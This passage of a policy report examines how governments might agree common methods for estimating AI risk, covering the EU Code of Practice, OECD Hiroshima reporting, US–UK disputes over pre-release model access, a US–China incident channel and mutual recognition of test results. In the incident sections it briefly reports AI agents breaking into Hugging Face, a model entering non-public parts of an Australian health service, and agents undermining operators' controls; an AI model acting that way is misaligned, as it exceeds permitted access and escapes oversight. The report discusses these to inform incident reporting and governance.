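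The AI Office's first decisions will matter for a common method. If it rejected a company's estimate because the estimate covered only one scenario or described the risk only as "moderate", other companies would learn what the Office expects. A taskforce of signatories, which the Office chairs, could also agree on one format without a formal decision. European regulators could thus arrive at common units and perhaps a common threshold that the Code's drafters did not include. This would probably take several years, and companies could challenge the decisions in court.

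### What companies tell the OECD

The other international template is a questionnaire in which organisations report how they follow a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 group of large democracies agreed the code in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it began that year under Japan's presidency. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened the reporting scheme in February 2025 and published the first reports that April.

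OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* sets out the first version, with 39 numbered questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions |
|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 |
| Managing risks and protecting information | 8 |
| Publishing information about AI systems | 5 |
| Governance and incidents | 8 |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 2 |
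| Research on safety and social risks | 4 |
| Benefits for people and the world | 4 |

Most questions let the company describe its approach in its own words, such as how it defines "unreasonable risks" or conducts tests before release. One question covers whether the company uses quantitative or qualitative measures of risk, and with what caveats, but a company can answer it fully without giving an estimate. No question includes a threshold.

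*広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for organisations that want to join the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, lists the 25 organisations that had reported by 1 May 2026. Nine were Japanese and seven were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. None was Chinese. The other nine included a Canadian telecoms company and a South Korean preparatory school.

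In OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, staff who reviewed the first 20 reports acknowledge that comparability is "sometimes limited" because the framework was open to both frontier developers and small teams. OECD's working paper on those reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers topics from risk management to content labelling. Larger companies tended to describe more advanced tests and risks to society as a whole, and developers of very capable models used capability thresholds. Others wrote about particular applications.

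Participants wanted clearer guidance, a shared glossary and separate questions for different kinds of organisation. They also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, because it could penalise honest companies and discourage others from taking part. That concern is fair, since a company gains nothing by admitting to a problem in a voluntary scheme. A risk ceiling would be harsher than a ranking, because a company that reported a high figure could lose the right to release its model.

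The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information, but someone else would probably have to discover it. The OECD says a report takes three or four hours to complete, whereas the nine experts in the SaferAI study needed weeks or months to assess one kind of ransomware attack.

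### The 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It mixes multiple-choice questions with written answers, distinguishes companies that build models from those that build or use applications, and takes account of AI agents. The OECD (2026) reports that organisations from seven countries tested it before the launch. More than 50 pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Anthropic and Google, which had completed the first version, were not on the launch list.

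The OECD's press release (2026) describes the answers as "comparable information". This is more plausible for the new version because multiple-choice answers can be counted, so a researcher could find out, for example, what share of model developers use outside testers. But two developers that tick the same box may run very different tests, and a ticked box gives less detail than the paragraph it replaced.

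The revision mainly aimed to attract small and medium-sized firms. The Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando were among those that pledged to report. Broadening participation makes sense if the purpose is to spread good habits across the economy, but it moves the scheme further from catastrophic risk, which depends mainly on a few developers. The next review will cover reports received by 1 September 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

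### Could either become the common template?

The best argument that one of these frameworks could serve as the common method is that the same companies appear in almost all of them. The table shows which schemes some of the main developers have joined.

| Developer | EU Code, safety chapter | White House accord | First Hiroshima report | On the launch list for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
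| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Four of the six signatories to the White House accord also follow the Code's safety chapter. A developer would rather write one risk framework than several, because each extra version costs money and gives regulators a chance to find contradictions. Stelling and colleagues note that both the Code and California's law rely on company frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. If the EU required a yearly probability for a defined event, the same company would have the figure ready for California and for the auditors it hires under the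 accord.

This could spread a method without a treaty, and faster than diplomats could write one. But companies would spread the version that suits them, as the banks did with their risk models. They could also prepare a separate assessment for Europe or delay releasing a model there. Apple and Meta have held back AI features from the EU, citing its rules.

The argument also fails for China. No Chinese company has signed the Code, and none was among the 25 that reported to the OECD under the Hiroshima scheme, which is open only to organisations based in eligible jurisdictions. The AI Act applies to Chinese developers that put their models on the European market, whether or not they have signed the Code, but in practice the EU would find it difficult to fine a developer that publishes its weights online and has no offices or assets in Europe.

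Neither template sets a number, but the Code is much closer to what a ceiling needs because it already requires an estimate of probability and severity, the evidence behind it and a decision that depends on the result. The AI Office would mainly have to prescribe the event, period, baseline and units. Developers must also take account of relevant information from international initiatives that the AI Office endorses, and the Code names the network of AI institutes as an example.

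China could use much of the same structure without adopting a European document. The yellow and red lines in the Shanghai framework work much like the Code's tiers, and the main threats it covers are similar. A Chinese laboratory that has tested models against such lines could fill in a large part of a model report. Beijing would be far less likely to accept the AI Office as the judge of the result, and the Trump administration, which has rejected compulsory approval of models at home, would probably object as well.

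The Hiroshima questionnaire would be easier to extend, since the OECD could add a question on the yearly probability of a defined catastrophe and ask only frontier developers to answer it. With no one checking the answers, a reckless company could report the lowest figure.

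## Secrecy and access between the US, Britain and China in 2026

A foreign government needs some access to a model to check its developer's risk estimate, and in 2026 that access depended heavily on the US government. US officials reportedly asked companies to withhold new models even from Britain, a close ally, until US agencies had tested them. The United States and China agreed only to talk about testing and to warn each other of serious incidents.

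### Britain loses and regains early access

UK AISI relies on developers to lend it their models voluntarily, and it sends them its findings so that they can fix the problems it finds. It has roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how useful early access could be. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that UK AISI published its cyber tests within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Two days later the British government wrote to business leaders about the danger.

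American controls on such models tightened in June, when the US government temporarily barred foreign users from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A minister told the House of Lords that month that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to the models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that Mythos 5 was restored first to a set of American organisations, with government approval.

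Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, but UK AISI did not get access to it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

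Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

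It is less certain that this request kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it did, while Mint says only that Anthropic appeared to have complied. A senior American official said that reviewing models at home first had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, around the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the government did not apply it to every company.

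The Americans had a reasonable security argument for restricting access. Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws in important software, so whoever gets such a model first learns where other countries' systems are weak. UK AISI recruits partly from intelligence agencies, which makes the concern easier to understand. But restricting access means fewer teams test the model, so scoring errors like those in the institutes' joint exercises are easier to miss.

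Waiting could also leave the British no time to test a model before its release, even though six days were enough in April. This would happen if American officials used the full 30 days of early access allowed by the White House order of June 2026 and the company then released the model at once.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration. LBC attributes the change to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Companies may still refuse, and outsiders may not find out if they do. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan was asked in January which developers had given UK AISI early access, and he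 replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested".

Britain now wants other countries to rely on the institute as well. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered them the institute's expertise. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) promises details of new international standards before the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in December. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. A third country that used British results in its own risk estimate would still depend indirectly on American permission.

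### Two descriptions of the US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments describe the arrangement differently. The table draws on Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

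| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Testing before release | On the agenda, according to the Treasury secretary | Not in the public summary |

The difference in names could affect which incidents a dialogue covers. If the federal definition of super intelligence (SI) that Trump has ordered covers only the most powerful models, an accident with a smaller Chinese model might belong in a dialogue on AI but not in one on SI.

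Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They could share these methods without sharing models or results. Much of the American method is already public, in the draft guide to automated tests and the institutes' joint advice, so the United States could take part without revealing much more. The less familiar information would be practical details, such as how long testers work on a model before concluding that it cannot do something.

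Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in more general terms that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would develop "joint guardrails", although he had been reluctant to add any in September. He did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

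### When one government should warn the other

EconoTimes reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Analysts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

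Applying these thresholds to the incidents of 2026 would give different results. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an American company, met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. That would meet neither threshold, because the service was in a third country and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

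Triolo also pointed out that both governments first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. The United States moved toward this on 9 October, when Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute, has proposed shared terms for describing risks and a set of response levels instead of one fixed red line. This approach suits an alert channel well. In a simple version, unauthorised access that caused no damage might lead to a message between technical staff, while harm to a hospital would bring in senior officials. The top level could cover incidents affecting nuclear command systems, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued should quickly reach both leaders.

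Response levels would let two governments cooperate without first agreeing on the exact point at which AI becomes unacceptable. The governments could also choose a level based on an incident's visible effects and keep the intelligence behind that judgement secret. But a government embarrassed by an accident could rate it one level too low, and the other side might not be able to tell. The levels also would not set a risk ceiling unless the two countries agreed what probability of harm each one represents.

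### American tests of Chinese models

The United States can test many Chinese models without China's help, because companies such as DeepSeek publish the weights. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and concluded that they lagged behind American ones and that attackers could more easily hijack agents built on them.

Part of the measured gap may come from how companies release their models. Companies that sell access to a model can run filters on their own servers, while anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. A Chinese developer could object that this makes such comparisons unfair, but the difference is worth counting in a risk ceiling because attackers can also run the downloaded model without filters.

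The developer could also question CAISI's motives, given its stated aim of promoting American values and its check of the models' political answers. That does not make its security results wrong. If CAISI published the tasks and settings, Chinese researchers could run the same tests on the same weights.

They could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic made available only to American organisations. If the two countries exchanged test results, China would therefore receive American figures that it could not check, while the United States could check many of China's. American companies would also be reluctant to let Chinese testers study models that the US government had just withheld from Britain.

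### Which inputs are secret

A risk estimate combines information that governments classify with information that companies own.

| Input | Who holds it | Why they withhold it | What they might share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and skill of attackers | Intelligence agencies | It could reveal their sources | An agreed public range |
| Weapons knowledge and the test tasks based on it | Government laboratories and testers | It could help attackers | How specialists wrote and checked the tasks |
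| Unreleased models and versions without safeguards | Developers | Theft, competition and government controls | Supervised tests on the developer's computers |
| Usage data, such as how many people ask about pathogens | Developers | Privacy and competition | Monthly totals |
| Successful jailbreaks | Testers and developers | Others could copy them | Success rates |

Testing is particularly difficult when both the test questions and the model weights are secret. If a foreign institute runs classified biology questions on a developer's servers, the developer could record them. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it loses control of its most valuable product. Engineers could set up a sealed computer that deletes the questions and releases only a score, but both sides would have to trust the people who built it.

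### What evaluators could disclose

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out the Canadian institute's advice on openness mentioned earlier. It distinguishes three audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and other institutes, could get more sensitive information under controls. Developers may need the full findings, including weaknesses, so they can fix them.

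For dangerous topics, the paper suggests that evaluators describe how they made and checked their questions and perhaps provide invented examples. They should also disclose any conflict of interest and report a margin of error. In the paper's example, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent. A government that received only the 83 might wrongly conclude that a rival's model scoring 87 was more capable.

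This system works best among governments that already trust one another. The paper names the members of the institutes' network as examples of trusted recipients, and China is not a member. Britain is a member, but membership did not get it early access to Mythos 5.1.

Governments that trust each other less could share results without the tasks, then let each other check a small sample of the tasks. Suppose an institute reports a score on 200 secret questions and lets foreign reviewers choose 50 at random to inspect. If it had marked 20 of the 200 wrongly, the reviewers would almost certainly find at least one error. If it had marked only two wrongly, they would have about a 44 per cent chance of finding one, but those errors could change the score by at most one percentage point. The institute would have to replace the 50 inspected questions afterwards.

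The tested side would also want to know that the institute had not changed the questions after seeing the answers. The institute could use a **sealed test**, in which it calculates a digital fingerprint of the whole question set and gives the tested side that fingerprint before the test. Changing even one word would produce a different fingerprint, so a match would show that the questions had not changed, but not whether they were good.

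A sample of weapons questions would be too dangerous to show to ordinary reviewers. Reviewers whom both governments had vetted could read the questions in a secure room and report only whether the scoring was sound. But a qualified reviewer probably works on weapons or biosecurity at home, and even without taking notes might learn which methods of attack the other country considers most dangerous. Reviewers from a third country would be less threatening, if both governments could agree on the country.

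States could also **share only their assumptions**. The pathogen example used earlier has the form:

added risk = number of groups × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

With the model, each group's chance of success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. A state could publish these two figures without saying how many groups its intelligence agencies are watching. Analysts elsewhere could then question the assumption about how much the model helps.

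The secret number of groups that try each year could still decide whether a model passes. The added risk is 2 in 1,000 if one group tries and about 10 in 1,000 if five do. Under a ceiling of 5 in 1,000 on added risk, the model would pass in the first case and fail in the second. The method also works less well if the model encourages more groups to try, because the threefold increase would then understate the model's effect.

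The states could agree on a public number of attacker groups, such as two, to use in every official estimate. A government with secret evidence of more groups could use a higher number without explaining why. It could not use secret evidence to justify a lower number, because nobody else could check whether the evidence existed.

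## Common rules, mutual recognition and the order of steps

If governments agreed to use the same public figure for the number of attacker groups in every estimate, they would share one input and keep control of the others. How much more they need to share depends on which disagreements a common rule can remove. The table compares the earlier cases and an OECD scheme under which members accept each other's chemical safety tests.

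| Case | What people measured | What they shared | What each party decided | Who checked | Did a limit hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake studies | Yearly chance of strong shaking | Much of the evidence | Which experts to ask, and how | Scientific reviewers | No common limit |
| Ammonia plant | Frequency and reach of accidents | Documents, then assumptions | Failure data and gas models | The organisers | Teams split over the same house |
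| Nuclear tests | Explosive yield | The limit, then access and site data | How to convert signals into yield | The rival state | Yes, or very nearly |
| Bank capital | Risk of losses on loans | The formula | The estimates fed into it | National supervisors | On paper, though low estimates hid some risk |
| Greenhouse gases | Yearly emissions | Accounting methods | National data and forest boundaries | Foreign experts | Forest rules loosened the Kyoto targets |
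| Joint AI tests | Test scores | Tasks and some settings | What a score means | The other institutes | No limit |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk from each model | Steps and reports | Scenarios and acceptable risk | The EU AI Office | No common limit |
| Chemical tests | Effects of a chemical | Test methods and laboratory standards | Whether to allow the chemical | Inspectors, including foreign ones | No common limit |

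### Why some differences shrank and others moved

Teams' results differed less when they assessed the same thing, saw each other's working and had nothing to gain from a particular answer. The three institutes' maths scores nearly matched once they had compared their code. Fixing a few assumptions cut the spread of estimates for one ammonia accident from a factor of 20,000 to 6. In both cases, much of the disagreement came from teams interpreting the question differently, so they could reduce it without new facts. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests, by contrast, depended on how different rocks carry seismic waves, which only measurements could settle.

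When people had a stake in the result, they often shifted their disagreement to whatever the rules left open. The Basel rules gave large banks the same formula, but banks that wanted to hold less capital could still enter lower estimates of the probability of default. Governments with fixed emission targets negotiated generous rules for counting forests toward those targets. Each new rule leaves fewer choices open, but makes the remaining ones matter more to anyone who wants a different result.

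No company's release depended on the scores in the joint AI tests, so the tests may make cooperation look easier than it would be under a ceiling. An institute would probably argue harder about the settings if its result could stop its own country's leading developer from selling a model.

If states fixed every input, they would all make the same mistakes, and a government with good evidence about its own attackers could not use that evidence.

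### How countries accept each other's chemical tests

States can harmonise by all using the same method, or they can keep their own methods and accept each other's results, which is called mutual recognition. The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data scheme combines the two. Countries use the same tests for chemicals and accept each other's results, but make their own decisions about the chemicals.

The main reason was cost. OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* puts the price of testing one new pesticide ingredient at about €21.5 million, and companies often sell the same pesticide in many countries. The scheme has three parts:

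- The OECD's Test Guidelines describe how to carry out each test.
- Its principles of Good Laboratory Practice set standards for running the laboratory, such as how staff calibrate equipment, handle animals and keep records.
- Each country inspects its own laboratories, and a team of inspectors from other countries evaluates that national programme every ten years.

A binding OECD decision of 1981 requires members to accept data that another member's laboratory produced under these rules. If a government has good reason to doubt a laboratory, it can ask the country concerned about the laboratory's compliance. Companies can tell the OECD when a country rejects a study.

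The scheme now covers the OECD's 38 members and seven other countries, including India and Brazil, and saves about €309 million a year, according to the OECD's *Testing of chemicals*. A country outside the OECD joins provisionally and becomes a full participant only after the OECD has evaluated its inspection programme.

Suppose an Indian laboratory finds that a pesticide does not harm rats at daily doses of up to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Regulators in two other countries accept the study. One divides the dose by 100, because people may be more sensitive than rats, and sets a safe limit of 3 milligrams a day for a 60-kilogram person. The other divides by 300 and sets a limit of 1 milligram. If people in both countries would eat 2 milligrams a day, the first regulator approves the pesticide and the second refuses it. The regulators disagree only about the number to divide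 by, which both can see and defend, and nobody has to repeat the experiment.

### What an AI version could recognise

States could recognise each other's AI test results in this way. For example, an inspected institute could report that a named version of a model, with stated tools and ten attempts per task, solved 31 of 40 tasks. Other governments would accept the result and decide for themselves how much danger it represents. They would not need to see the secret test questions about weapons if they trusted the inspections.

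Developers might support such a scheme because, as with chemical companies, one accepted set of tests would save them work. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected that the British and American institutes test models differently.

States could accept evidence of a dangerous ability from any competent institute, but accept a finding that a model lacks such an ability only if the testers had made an agreed minimum effort to find it. When a model breaks into a test network, foreign specialists can check how it did so from the institute's logs. They cannot easily tell from logs of 20 failed attempts whether the model lacks the ability or the testers gave it poor instructions.

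The chemical scheme would need several changes to work for AI. A pesticide is the same substance from one year to the next, but a developer can update a model or connect it to better tools, so an AI result would have to expire. Inspections every ten years would be too rare. A laboratory can obtain a sample of a chemical fairly easily, but access to a model can be blocked, as when American officials kept new models from Britain's institute for several weeks.

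States could not yet recognise each other's risk estimates, because that would mean accepting another government's views on how many attackers there are, which experts to trust and how well a company's safeguards work. In the earlier biology example, two states with the same test score reached estimates that differed tenfold. Even chemical regulators, who have shared data for more than 40 years, still decide separately. They do share some of the assessment work, however, and countries cooperating through the OECD have produced initial assessments of about 1,200 widely used chemicals.

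### Six steps before a ceiling

States that want a numerical ceiling on risk would probably need to take six steps first. The table pairs each step with a case in which its absence caused trouble.

| Step | What happened without it | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and incident definitions | The safety report and the UN panel defined loss of control differently | Members of the institutes' network have a joint glossary; the US and China have not published a definition of an incident |
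| Event and metric | Two expert panels gave probabilities for very different catastrophes | California and New York have matching definitions, but no states have agreed on a metric |
| A few reference threat models | Teams assessing the ammonia plant imagined different tank ruptures | The EU, China, the US and Britain name similar threats but have written no joint threat models |
| Common test protocol | Three institutes gave one model different maths scores | The network's ten members have joint guidance, without agents |
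| Every state estimates the same reference system | The US and the Soviet Union argued for years without a calibration explosion | Network members have tested the same models but not estimated harm |
| Published assumptions and outside review | Banks lowered their estimates through choices that supervisors could hardly check | Signatories of the EU Code report to the AI Office, but no system of foreign review exists |

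Even the word "baseline" could cause confusion. According to a UN transcript, a co-chair of the organisation's dialogue on AI governance said that Secretary-General Guterres had stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them. There the word apparently meant minimum standards, but risk analysts use it for the situation without the AI system.

States should agree on incident definitions early because this requires disclosing few secrets and would help governments start collecting evidence. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they also wanted developers to keep frontier models under independent oversight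 and, at first, disconnected from outside networks. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that the scientists' letter recommended reporting every security incident in which containment fails. The AI researcher Yann LeCun did not sign it, and has argued that recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential danger. A registry of incidents would be useful even if he is right, because engineers need records of failures to prevent them. BetaKit also reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" to regulate testing and release.

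A registry of escapes would miss an important kind of harm, attacks in which people direct AI tools. Three American agencies published voluntary advice in October on AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description. The November cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which the government is treating as AI-enabled, would not fit if people were directing the AI tools. Analysts estimating the risk of misuse need records of both kinds of incident.

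States could agree on the event, the metric and the threat models together, starting with one biological attack and one cyberattack. An estimate would then cover only part of the total danger, so a state whose estimate fell below the ceiling could not claim that its AI models were safe overall. The detail of the threat models matters more than their number.

Work on the test protocol is the most advanced. China is outside the institutes' network, but it attended a meeting in Singapore in April 2026 on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a draft international standard for testing generative AI. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national bodies took part, including those of the United States and Britain. The standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, but such standards usually take several years to complete.

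If the reference model had public weights, a Chinese team could take part without joining the network or getting permission from American officials. The teams could also compare their estimates before any government knew whether its own models would exceed a ceiling.

### Should a limit wait for the method?

Talks about method can become a reason to do nothing. A November 2026 report by AI100, a project that reviews AI's effects on society, found that international talks on AI safety had made no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*. The European teams needed three years to assess one ammonia plant, and a government that opposes a ceiling could ask for another round of tests every time agreement came close.

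There is also good historical evidence that a limit can come before a common method. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons 16 years before their verification protocol took effect, and both stayed at or near the limit. OECD countries restricted polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, in 1973, eight years before they agreed to accept each other's tests.

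Those limits applied to things people could observe. A one-megaton test would have stood out even if the estimate of its size was off by a factor of two. If a national estimate of AI risk could be 30 times too low, a system with a yearly risk of about 1 in 330 might pass a ceiling of 1 in 10,000. A rough ceiling on probability would therefore rule out only extreme cases, and governments might not agree on which cases those were.

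States could put rough limits on behaviour or test results sooner. Fiona Jackson's *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (2025) describes a September 2025 call by more than 200 scientists and politicians for governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026, such as a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons. States could adopt such a ban without estimating risk. They could also agree that a developer must not publish the weights of a model that completes a simulated attack on a company network without human help. That rule would require only common terms and a test protocol, though, like other capability thresholds, it would not account for the number of attackers.

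Tests may also become outdated before states agree on them. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The network's July guidance warns about "saturated" tests, on which the best models all score too high to be told apart. States could agree in advance how to replace a test, and keep a reserve of unused tasks. These steps would not fully solve the problem, since the danger may come from an ability nobody has thought to test.

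The reference exercise would be less affected. Even with a year-old model, the results would show how much national teams differ in their judgement, and those differences probably change more slowly than the models do.

### Britain's G20 plan and American opposition

Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get an agreement. The group consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and produces about 85 per cent of world economic output, according to the UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026).

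IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists the four parts of Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact. People should keep control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. Burnham hopes leaders will agree to the compact at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

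The compact would help most with incident reports and outside review. None of its four parts sets a metric or a ceiling, and few people know what form the agreement will take, according to the Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report. HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026) reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act.

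The Trump administration opposes much of this. In September 2026 it won unanimous G20 support, including from China and Russia, for the non-binding Carolina Principles. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles favour rules for particular sectors and discourage new regulatory bodies for AI. Trump has also argued that American developers should largely police themselves, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). Europe's position is not much closer to the scientists' letter. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

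The early steps could still fit within the American position. The Carolina Principles support developing technical standards openly and transparently, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. Existing bodies could write the glossary and the test protocol, much as the OECD already runs the chemical scheme. Fifteen of the G20's 19 countries take part in that scheme, including India and Brazil, which are not in the institutes' network. The exceptions are China, Russia, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

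Britain has said it wants a "coalition of the willing" on AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Such a group could start the shared tests and let other countries join later, after an inspection of their institutes. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. This argument is hard to dispute for a ceiling, because American and Chinese institutions produce most of the notable AI models.
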